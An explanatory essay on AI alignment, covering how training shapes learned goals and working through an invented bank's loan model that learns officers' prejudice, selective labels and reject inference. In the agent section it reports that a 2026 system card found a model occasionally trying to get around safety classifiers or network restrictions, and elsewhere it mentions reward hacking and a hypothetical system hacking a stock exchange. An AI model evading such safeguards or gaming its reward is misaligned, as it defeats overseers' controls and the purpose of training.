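# AI alignment as getting a trained system to pursue the goals its builders intend, with the loan-approval example

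## How a trained system comes to have a goal

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals its builders intend. The problem arises because engineers no longer write explicit instructions for how most AI systems should behave. Instead, they train the system by collecting examples, choosing a way to score its answers, and letting a computer adjust it until the scores improve. For example, a bank that wants to know which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its old loan files, but those files contain only past decisions and payments, with no statement of what the bank wants. The model may learn something close to the bank's purpose or something different, and the bank can't tell which from a good score alone.

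### Searching for a program instead of writing one

The ordinary way to program a computer to play noughts and crosses is to write down what to do in each position, such as starting in a corner or taking the middle if the opponent has left it free. The programmer has to know how to play. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Cotra contrasts this with a method that works even if the programmer plays badly. The programmer specifies only what a legal strategy looks like, generates every possible one, plays them all against each other and keeps the winner. This is the crudest form of machine learning, and serious versions need the same ingredients: a space of candidate programs, a set of examples (the training data), a score for how well a candidate did on an example, and a procedure for getting from worse candidates to better ones.

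For a system that recognises pictures, the examples are images that people have labelled with the right answers ("beagle", "bicycle"), and the score counts how many of the system's answers match the labels. Engineers call a score a loss when a lower number is better. A program learning a game gets 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw, without anyone labelling individual moves. This kind of score is called a reward, and training on rewards is called reinforcement learning.

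Training adjusts a model's parameters by arithmetic. Take a model that predicts a shop's ice-cream sales from the temperature x by the formula ax + b. The parameters are a and b, and the loss is the square of the difference between actual and predicted sales. Suppose a is 2 and b is 0, and the shop sells 50 ice creams on a 20-degree day. The model predicts 40, so the loss is 100. If a were 2.1, it would predict 42 and the loss would be 64. The computer can tell which way to change a without trying other values, by calculating the derivative of the loss with respect to a. This is −2x(actual − predicted), here −400, and the minus sign means that increasing a slightly would reduce the loss. The computer therefore increases a slightly and repeats the step on another day's figures. A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them, and gradient descent,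 the usual training method, takes this step for all the parameters at once. The largest networks already had hundreds of billions of parameters when Cotra was writing in 2021. Engineers don't choose these numbers one by one or code the patterns that the network responds to; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, the network's features come out of the optimisation.

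The calculation doesn't include the shop's reason for wanting a forecast. A shopkeeper who never wants to turn a customer away and one who never wants to throw stock out will get the same a and b if they supply the same sales figures and the same loss. The first should have chosen a loss that penalizes low forecasts more than high ones. Builders also make other choices that affect the result, such as the size of the network and its starting point, but these are not specific to their purpose, since much the same sort of network can sort photographs or play Go. The builders' particular purpose can affect the system only through the data and the score.

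### Three things that can differ

The intended goal is what the builders want the system to achieve, whether or not they can write it down. The training objective is the score that training raises, or the loss it lowers, together with the data used to calculate it. The learned goal is the rule or aim that best describes what the trained system does, including on cases that were not in the training data.

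Jones (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, gives the example of a company whose owners want it to be valuable. A computer cannot score value directly, so the engineers reward a rising share price, a measurable proxy that usually goes along with the intended goal. The system might then learn to aim for news articles that report a rising price. If it hacks the stock exchange to push the price up, it meets the training objective without making the company more valuable. If it hires journalists to report a rise that never happened, it achieves neither the training objective nor the owners' goal. Researchers call the mismatch between the intended goal and the proxy outer misalignment, and the mismatch between the proxy and the learned goal inner misalignment, though they disagree about where to draw the line between them.

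DeepMind researchers had drawn a similar division some years earlier. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that, according to Analytics India Magazine, distinguished the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). "Revealed" is a good word because nobody writes the learned goal down, and people have to infer it from what the system does.

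A system trained on one objective can end up with another goal because training compares candidates only by their scores on the training examples. Two rules that agree on all the examples score the same, even if they would behave differently elsewhere, so something other than the score determines which one the system learns. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, draws an analogy with natural selection, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness, although it would be wrong to describe a human being as trying to maximise fitness. The analogy is loose, since evolution and gradient descent work by quite different means, but the argument about scores does not depend on it.

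Some of these systems have goals only in a loose sense. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, has no plans, and its learned goal is only shorthand for the rule that best predicts its outputs. Jones mentions medical classifiers that detect rulers in the image rather than medically relevant features. Such a classifier scores well as long as rulers and disease appear together. When it is shown a ruler next to healthy tissue, "ruler detector" predicts its output better than "disease detector" does, and this is all we mean by saying that its goal is to detect rulers.

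The word "goal" fits an AI agent better. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a browser and a memory, and to code that lets it act many times in a row. A user states an aim in plain language and the agent works out steps towards it. The goal helps explain the agent's choices, because when one route to an outcome is blocked, the agent takes another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model the company released in July 2026, gives a real example. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the company concluded that these attempts served the user's task and no independent goal. This is a developer's interpretation of its own model, but one can sensibly ask which goal an agent's action serves, and one cannot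 ask that about the ruler classifier. Giving an agent instructions doesn't avoid the problem of training either, because the model had to learn how to respond to them.

### How developers make current language models

Developers first train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing but has no particular job until post-training gives it one. In post-training, the model learns first from sample answers and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions become the reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can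 judge instead, by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) favors this approach because it removes a learned component that a model could game. Developers have since extended it to tasks with less clear right answers, using a verifier that marks answers against a rubric covering style and preference as well as correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that these verifiers make mistakes.

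An overseer is any person or system whose judgement of the model's work feeds back into training. Some overseers are AI systems, and others are crowd workers, whom Anthropic engages through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model with hostile prompts. Anthropic also has a written constitution, which describes the values it wants its models to act on, and it aimed to bring Opus 5's behaviour into line with this document during post-training. The constitution is about as close as any developer comes to writing down the intended goal, but it affects the parameters in the same way as everything else, through examples and scores.

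Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write out the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage. Training looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r is the reward. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model it started as, and the constant c sets how much the reward counts against that movement. The computer samples responses, scores them, shifts the parameters towards the better-scoring ones, and goes round again. Nobody wants closeness to the old model for its own sake. The term is there because pushing on the reward alone spoils the model's fluency and invites reward hacking, that is, scoring well in a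 way that defeats the purpose of the score.

Experiments by Clay and colleagues show that what a model learns depends on much more than the reward. In one, a model earned a reward only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that already did so about 3.5% of the time learned the behaviour after 40 steps without progress. A smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did, because it hardly ever produced the quotation and so was hardly ever rewarded. Partial credit for near misses can solve this problem. Earlier researchers had found that one family of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Clay and colleagues' explanation is that a model already inclined to the right answers produces those most often, so even random rewards mostly reinforce them, provided the prompts are all mathematics. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards make the model worse. These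 are toy experiments that measure skill rather than aims, but they are evidence against the idea that a model simply learns whatever its reward encodes.

### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised this worry before any of these methods existed, in a lecture of December 1959 that *Science* published the next spring. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses checkers-playing machines that reweighted factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces to fit the record of games won and lost, which is recognisably training. After 10 to 20 hours, such a machine could beat its programmer. Wiener wrote that when a machine is too fast for people to correct in time, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

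In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that has learned from war games, under rules of victory that do not match what the country wants, wins on points at the cost of national survival. In both cases, people specified something other than what they wanted. Wiener assumes that the machine will pursue whatever purpose people put into it, so his sentence does not cover a machine that learns a further purpose of its own.

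The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem "value alignment" and, according to an essay on OpenMind, quoted Wiener to state it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) used the same folklore as Wiener, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie, and added King Midas. He summarised the stories as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", in a passage reproduced by FHI, a research institute at Oxford. Elsewhere on Edge, an online magazine of ideas, he traced the problem to the way AI researchers, like economists, take the utility function (the numerical statement of which outcomes are better) as given and work on maximising it. A machine can therefore get better at maximising its utility function without making decisions that are better for people. Russell wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee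 would learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to desire coffee itself. He did not expect this to be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed.

In April 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a narrower target for alignment than "human values". He defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this intent alignment. The definition doesn't require H to want anything good. Christiano calls it extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. The definition also refers to an operator, where Jones refers to a system's creators. The two are roughly the same for a bank's loan model, but they differ for a public chatbot, whose user may ask for something harmful that the developer never intended. Google DeepMind's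 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats that case separately, as misuse.

### Failing to try and failing for lack of ability

Under this definition, an aligned system can still get things wrong. Christiano imagines an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to do what the employer wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

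Jones's examples of such competence failures are a medical system that gives dangerous recommendations and a house-price estimator that loses its owners a lot of money. Both systems have the right goal, an accurate recommendation or price, but fail to achieve it. The ruler classifier has the wrong goal. More skill should make the estimator's prices more accurate, whereas more skill at what the classifier already does would let it find rulers in blurrier photographs. The remedies also differ. Google DeepMind's plan relies on standard safety engineering, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, while its strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight.

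It is often hard to tell which kind of failure a language model has shown. Jones points out that changing the prompt, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step, can produce much better work from the same model, so a bad first answer is poor evidence that the model can't do the task. Anthropic was surprised at how often Opus 5 sounded confident in an answer it was unsure of. Not knowing the answer is a lack of ability, but the confident tone is harder to classify because two different causes would produce the same text. The model may be poor at reporting its own uncertainty, or training may have given it a tendency to sound sure because its judges preferred answers that did.

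## A loan model that learns the wrong lesson, worked through

A loan model that picks up past prejudice is a common illustration of misalignment, and introductions to the subject use similar examples. IBM's explainer *What is AI alignment?*, for instance, describes a hiring tool that learns from data on a male workforce and might then mark down qualified women. The example below uses an invented bank and invented figures to show how this happens.

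This bank wants to approve the applicants who will repay. It has files on 1,000 past applications, 500 from a district called North and 500 from a district called South. In each district 400 applicants would repay a loan and 100 would not, so the two districts are equally safe to lend to. But the bank's officers approved 450 applicants in North and only 150 in South.

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
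|---|---|---|
| North, approved | 400 | 50 |
| North, refused | 0 | 50 |
| South, approved | 150 | 0 |
| South, refused | 250 | 100 |

The bank never sees this whole table, because it doesn't find out what the 400 people it refused would have done. To give the model a fair chance, suppose too that every file includes a credit record that predicts repayment perfectly, as no real data would. The record is clean for the 800 applicants who would repay and patchy for the 200 who would not.

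### Case A: the label is the officers' decision

The engineers train a model to predict whether the officers approved an application, a convenient label because every file has one. They want the model to approve people who will repay, and it could easily learn to do this by approving applicants with clean records and refusing those with patchy ones. It could also learn to approve applications from North and refuse those from South.

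The postcode rule matches the officers' decisions on 450 approvals in North and 350 refusals in South, a total of 800. The intended rule matches only 700, because the officers approved 50 non-repayers in North and refused 250 repayers in South. Training increases the number of matches, so it favours the postcode rule. Judged by repayment, the postcode rule is right about the 400 repayers in North and the 100 non-repayers in South, which is 500 cases out of 1,000, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

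| Rule | Matches the officers' decisions | Right about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve North, refuse South | 800 | 500 |
| Approve exactly those who will repay | 700 | 1,000 |
| Copy the officers exactly | 1,000 | 700 |
| Approve everyone | 600 | 800 |

The computer has calculated correctly. The label records what the officers decided, and an applicant's district predicts those decisions better than the applicant's ability to repay does.

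A subtler model could combine the postcode with the credit record and give each applicant a probability, but the best estimates it could learn would still be the officers' approval rates. The officers approved all the North applicants with clean records, half of those with patchy records, 150 of the 400 South applicants with clean records (37.5%), and none of those with patchy records. The model would therefore correctly predict how likely the officers were to approve each applicant, but it would give a South applicant who is certain to repay a lower score than a North applicant who is certain not to.

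If the files also contain whatever else swayed the officers, an even better learner can reproduce all 1,000 decisions. It repeats their 50 bad loans and 250 mistaken refusals, so it is right about repayment in 700 cases, up from 500. More files from the same officers or a larger network can't improve on that, because the mistakes are in the labels.

Approving everyone scores better than the officers when every error counts equally. But a bank that loses ten times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one would do better with its officers, who made 550 good loans and 50 bad ones, than by approving everyone, which would produce 800 good loans and 200 bad ones. The intended rule is better than both, whatever the ratio of the loss on a bad loan to the earnings on a good one.

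### Deleting the postcode

The obvious remedy is to remove the postcode column and train again, which would work if nothing else in the files revealed the district. The model would then have only the credit record to use. The officers approved 550 of the 800 clean records and 50 of the 200 patchy ones, so the rule that best matched their decisions would be the intended one, to approve the clean records.

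Now suppose that the files also name the branch where each person applied, that 480 of the 500 people in each district used their local branch, and that the officers ignored the branch. The rule "approve people who applied at the North branch" matches the officers' decisions in 776 cases, slightly fewer than the postcode rule but still more than the intended one. It correctly predicts repayment in 500 cases, as before.

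How closely does a column have to track the district to cause this trouble? When a rule places an applicant in the correct district, it matches the officers' decision 80% of the time on average (90% in North and 70% in South). When it places an applicant in the wrong district, it matches 20% of the time. If the rule gets the district right for a share q of applicants, the number of matches is therefore

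$$1000\,[0.8q + 0.2(1-q)] = 200 + 600q$$

This passes 700 once q is above five-sixths. Several columns can pass 700 together even if none of them does alone. Suppose three columns each indicate the correct district for 80% of applicants, with independent errors. A rule that uses one of them scores 680, which is below the intended rule's score. A majority vote of the three is right about the district 89.6% of the time and scores about 738. Gradient descent puts weight on those columns because doing so lowers the loss, even if nobody tells the model that districts exist.

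Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They list it in a "catalog of evils" alongside redlining, which means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour. Their example is a website that deletes the fields for a user's sex and sexual orientation but keeps months of browsing history from which both can be worked out. They add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if no one has noticed it. Leaving out the sensitive column is called fairness through unawareness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges it generally insufficient because other columns, such as location, can reveal the missing information. Analysts also rely on redundant encoding when they audit lenders. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett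 and colleagues studied a platform that could not legally ask applicants for their race, so it estimated the probabilities by a standard method based on surnames and geography.

Deletion can still help if it goes far enough. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) tested it on a health-care problem where the label was a patient's future medical costs but the goal was to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Their data, a synthetic version of real records, included both cost and need. They removed the demographic columns and past spending, which cut the predictors from 150 to 128, and the smaller model found more of the high-need patients at every programme size they tried. But they could confirm this only because they had a measure of need, and the bank in Case A has looked only at approvals.

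Dwork and colleagues propose to constrain the decisions themselves. They require

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where x and y are two applicants, M(x) gives the probabilities of approving and refusing x, D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of lending. If a North applicant and a South applicant are equally likely to repay, d between them is zero and the bank has to give them the same chance. This rules out the postcode rule whichever columns the model builds it from. Somebody has to supply d, however, and for this bank that means saying which applicants are equally likely to repay, which is just what the officers' decisions failed to record. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the availability of such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

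### Case B: the label is repayment

A better label is whether the borrower repaid, which is what the bank wanted to know. The bank has this label only for the 600 people it approved. All 150 approved applicants from South repaid, compared with 400 of the 450 (89%) from North. These records make South look like the safer district, although the true repayment rate is 80% in both.

The officers' prejudice had the opposite effect from Case A. They were so much stricter with South applicants that they approved only safe ones, which makes the whole district look safe. Suppose the bank trusts these records and starts lending to everyone in South. It expects no defaults, but in a population like this one, 100 of 500 borrowers default. Of the 400 people it refused, 250 would have repaid, but the records don't show this.

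Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a paper of that name. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its example: a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the situation compactly as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*$$

where Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if anyone observes it and 0 if not, and Y is what goes into the data. If Y\* is 1 for a person who repays, Y is 0 for a defaulter and also 0 for everyone the bank refused. An engineer who forgets about Z will count the 250 good applicants whom the officers turned away in South as defaulters, and the prejudice of Case A comes back through a label called "repaid".

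A refused applicant may not have a true outcome at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between a label that exists for everyone but stays hidden and one that exists only if the lender approves the loan. A tumour is there whether or not a doctor looks for it, but a person who never got a loan has neither repaid it nor defaulted. Whether they would have repaid is a question about a loan that nobody made, and the answer might depend on the amount and the interest rate.

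The South files contain no defaulters, which is a worse problem than a shortage of data. Banasik points out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that a credit model can learn to tell good prospects from bad ones only if some bad ones got into the database by accident. The North files include 50 defaulters, but the credit record alone can't make up for their absence in South. The rules "people with clean records repay" and "people with clean records repay, and so does everyone in South" both fit all 600 known outcomes. The second is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 applicants, but nothing in the bank's files contradicts it.

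### Reject inference

Lenders have known about this problem for decades and try to correct for it with methods called reject inference. These methods use the applications the bank refused, for which it has all the usual data except the outcome. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) sorts the methods into augmentation, reweighing and extrapolation.

Reweighing (or reweighting) gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. Suppose the bank reweights by district. South makes up half of all applicants but only a quarter of the approved ones, so each approved South borrower counts as 500/150, or 3.33 people, and each North borrower as 500/450, or 1.11. The South borrowers now represent 500 people who all repay, and the North borrowers represent 444 repayers and 56 defaulters. This moves the bank's estimate of the overall repayment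 rate from 92% to 94%, further from the true rate of 80%. The estimate gets worse because the correction assumes that approved and refused applicants from the same district are equally likely to repay, but in South 100% of the approved applicants would repay and only 71% of the refused ones.

Statisticians say that labels are missing at random when, among people with the same recorded data, the chance of having a label doesn't depend on the outcome. If the bank reweighted by credit record as well as district, this condition would hold, but the method would still fail because there are no approved South applicants with patchy records to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) make the general point in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for a skewed sample often can't deal with selective labels, even when the decision-makers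 used only information in the data.

In augmentation, the bank fills in the missing outcomes by some rule and trains on the enlarged set. The simplest rule counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Alternatively, the bank can train a model on the approved applicants, use it to predict what the refused ones would have done, and treat those predictions as labels. If the bank scored by district, this method would label all 350 refused South applicants as repayers, and the new model would repeat the old one's mistake with higher confidence. Parcelling, a more cautious variant, divides the refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes a higher default rate in each band than approved applicants in that band had. The bank has to choose how much higher. The correct default rates here are 29% for refused applicants in South and 100% for those in North, but neither figure is in the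 repayment records by district.

Outside evidence is more promising. According to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson estimated whether rejected mortgage applicants would have defaulted from how well the applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. This adds new facts about the rejected applicants, but it helps less with those who have never had another loan.

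Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compared nine such methods on loans from Monedo, a company that made small loans to customers in Spain. Unlike most researchers in this field, they had a sample of applicants whom the lender had approved at random, so they could check each method against the whole range of people who apply. Their main measure was the share of loans that would go bad if the lender accepted the applicants a model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. That share was 23.9% for a model that ignored the refused applicants. Counting all of them as defaulters was the worst method, at 31.4%.

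The best method was the researchers' own, at 22.1%. It discards the refused applicants least like the approved ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those most like the approved ones, because they would add little. It then labels only the cases where a simple model is confident. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labeling everyone gave weaker models, because the harm from errors in the guessed labels outweighed the benefit of the extra coverage. Only four of the nine methods had a better average rank than doing nothing, and the researchers conclude that reject inference is a hard problem with modest potential.

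### Lending at random

The bank can find out directly what refused applicants would do by lending to some of them. Say the invented bank picks 40 of its 400 refused applicants at random. On average, 5 will come from North and 35 from South. Suppose all 5 in North default, while in South 25 repay and 10 default. Scaled up to the 350 people refused in South, that is about 250 repayers. Adding the 150 approved repayers gives 400 out of 500, the same as in North. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 35 leaves an error of about 15 percentage points either way. But a single default refutes the rule that everyone in South repays, and the bank's model can now learn from ten South defaulters, all with patchy records.

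If a repaid loan earns the bank £100 and a default costs it £1,000, the trial, which includes 15 bad loans, loses £12,500. The 250 good applicants whom the officers refused in South would have brought in £25,000, so the trial pays for itself if its results let the bank find at least half of the equivalent applicants in the next thousand. That is easy with a credit record as reliable as this one, but it may not be with real data.

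Approving applicants at random can be expensive. Of the 1,967 applicants Monedo approved this way, 66% went at least three months without paying, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the normal way. At the normal rate, about 530 fewer of these loans would have gone bad. The company's ordinary records were also misleading, since a manager who judged the whole pool of applicants by accepted customers would have estimated its bad rate at 39% rather than 66%.

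A lender can limit the damage by keeping the loans small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which a Nigerian lender approved half of 46,937 people whatever their credit score, unless they set off a fraud warning. The lender capped their first loans at randomly chosen amounts between about $3 and $36. The trial was designed to measure the effect on borrowers, because a default can hurt them as well as the lender. About three months later, the people who got automatic approval reported better well-being, and the results ruled out large short-term effects on income and spending in either direction. These findings give some reassurance about tiny loans but very little about mortgages. Blattner nevertheless recommends that banks try lending to some people with low scores to "see who pays", and told Stanford HAI that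 some financial technology firms already do.

### What a held-out test can detect

Engineers normally check a model with a held-out test, in which they set some files aside before training and score the finished model on them. The test is good at catching a model that has memorised its examples. A model that has learned that the officers approved application number 417, instead of anything about the kind of person who applied, will do very well on the training files and badly on the held-out files. The test also catches patterns that arose by chance in the training files, since they are unlikely to recur in the held-out files.

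The postcode pattern in Case A also appears in the held-out applications, because the same officers decided them with the same prejudice. If the bank holds back 200 files in the same proportions as the rest, the postcode rule matches the officers' decisions on 160 of them and the intended rule on 140. A bank that uses this test to pick its model will wrongly choose the postcode rule, and a larger test would only make it more confident in that choice.

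The test would also lead the bank to keep the postcode column. A model with no information about applicants gives everyone the average approval rate of 60%. Its mean squared error is 0.24 against the officers' decisions and 0.20 against repayment. With the postcode, the model predicts 90% for North and 30% for South. Its error against the officers' decisions falls to 0.15, but its error against repayment rises to 0.29.

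Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for squared error, in models where the extra column has a linear effect. Suppose that, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, the column is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Leaving the column out then always improves predictions of the true outcome. They explain the opposite-direction case with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there more often lead to arrest, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood makes a model better at predicting arrests, but may make it worse at predicting crime.

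In Case B, a held-out test is unreliable because it can only include people the bank approved. If the bank sets aside a fifth of its 600 repayment records, the 30 from South will all have repaid, so the rule that everyone in South repays will make no errors on the test. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) makes the general point that the evaluation data come from the decision system one is trying to improve. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted applicants predicted that about 1.4% of a model's approvals would be bad loans, but the true figure was about 21%.

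They corrected the test more successfully than the training. Their method puts the refused applicants back into the test set, randomly assigns each one an outcome using the probability implied by an existing score, measures the model's performance, and averages the results over many repetitions. On the Monedo loans, they measured how well a model ranked applicants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests on accepted applicants alone missed the true figure by about 0.12, while the corrected test missed it by about 0.01. The method corrects for missing labels, so it wouldn't help in Case A, where every file has a label but the label records the wrong thing.

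To catch the postcode rule, the bank needs a check that doesn't rely on the officers' decisions. It could compare approval rates by district, which requires no outcome data, and would find that the model approves everyone in North and no one in South. That gap should raise suspicion, but it doesn't prove error, since repayment rates can differ between districts. The bank's existing repayment records are better evidence. Tested on the 600 borrowers in those records, the postcode rule would turn away 150 people in South, all of whom repaid. An exact copy of the officers would do much better on the same test, approving all 600 and being right about 550 of them, but the test leaves out the 250 people in South whom it wrongly refuses.

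## What real lending models have learned

In real lending, nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, so researchers have to infer what a model has learned from scores, refusals and repayments. If two groups of applicants get different scores, the model may have learned from a label that recorded the wrong thing, as in Case A, or it may have had too little information about some applicants. The groups may also differ in how often they repay.

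### Credit scores and thin files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, on mortgage applicants drawn from the credit records of 50 million people. They counted applicants as defaulters, whether approved or refused, if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

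The study measured how often the score ranks a person who pays above a person who defaults. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. A second method, which relied partly on people whom banks had narrowly approved, put these gaps at 5% and 10%.

A noisy score can hurt good applicants even if it isn't too low on average. Blattner and Nelson assume that a lender combines an applicant's score with what is typical of the applicant's group. With a single score, the lender's best estimate is

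$$x = \frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0}$$

where s is what the score indicates about the applicant and μ is the group's average. The weight h is larger when the score is less noisy, and h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. Suppose that x measures creditworthiness, that the average is 0 in both groups, and that the lender approves anyone above 0.6. Two applicants both have scores that indicate 1. The first has a long credit history, so h is three times h₀, the estimate is 0.75 and the lender approves. The second has a thin file, so h only equals h₀, the estimate is 0.5 and the lender refuses. The same arithmetic protects some weak applicants with thin files, whose estimates also move towards the average.

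Credit scores are noisier for some groups, but using a single model for everyone explains little of the gap. American law forbids credit-scoring firms to use race, and minority applicants make up a small part of the data, so a single model might fit the majority and miss patterns that hold for the rest. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group, using several kinds of model, 364,979 applicants and as many as 219 facts from each credit report. They also tried giving the smaller group more weight in training. Neither change affected the gap much. The separate models relied on the same facts in much the same way, so the single model had missed little.

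Differences in the length, cleanness and variety of credit files explained more of the gap in accuracy, between 46% and 53% of it. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A serious default also makes a file less informative. Accuracy was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for people who had a serious default, which was also about twice as common among minority applicants.

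Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean files, where the task is to predict a first default. Blattner and Nelson wondered whether these people had defaulted on payday loans that ordinary credit files leave out, but adding payday records didn't help. They suspect that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any file, though the evidence is only suggestive.

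So the main fault here is that these lenders lack history on the people who apply, whereas the invented bank in Case B lacked outcomes for the people it refused. Refusals add to the lenders' shortage, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying it. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. They hold differences in actual default risk fixed, so part of the gap would remain even with a much better score. They also had to infer race from names and addresses, and default on a car loan is only a proxy for default on a mortgage.

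### Which loans earn less

Researchers can also look for errors in a lender's profits. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a fintech platform made in 2019, with no human involved in approval or pricing. They reasoned that a lender who sets interest rates that accurately reflect each borrower's risk should earn about the same return from every group. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has been overcharging that group for its risk.

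Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. Loans to Black borrowers and to men were therefore relatively cheap for their risk, while loans to women were relatively expensive.

Comparing default rates is simpler than comparing profits, but it can mislead. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and lends to anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a 3% risk and most in the other have an 8% risk, the second group will default more often, even though the lender used the same rule for both. Comparing profits avoids this problem as long as the lender wants the same return from everybody. This platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable,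 because they were among its riskier groups. Coots and colleagues also considered whether these borrowers had been better at shopping around, and found much the same pattern when they estimated returns as if everyone had accepted the first offer.

The platform wouldn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's score seems to have made similar errors, because at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The errors disappeared when the researchers gave their model race and gender. They calculated that lending on this basis, which would be illegal, would lower approvals for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise them for women by about 1.5.

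This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson, who gained almost nothing from separate models, because they measured how well a score ranks people. A score can rank women correctly against each other while overstating every woman's risk by two points. A model that uses gender can correct that overstatement without improving the ranking.

The platform's model was trained to predict repayment, which is what a lender wants to know, so it avoided Case A's mistake. It made systematic errors because it lacked race and gender, which carried some information about repayment that the other inputs did not. In Case A, removing the postcode improved the model because the postcode predicted the officers' decisions but not repayment. The law has reasons unrelated to accuracy for prohibiting the use of race and gender.

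The profit test also covers only loans the lender made. If a lender turned away half of its Black applicants at random and treated the rest fairly, its profits would look the same across groups.

### Default rates at an applicant's college

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its AI models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). No court ruled on the allegations, and Earnest denies them in the agreement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*).

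Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate in an applicant's score. This rate is the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. The attorney general's best-known allegation is that including it made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

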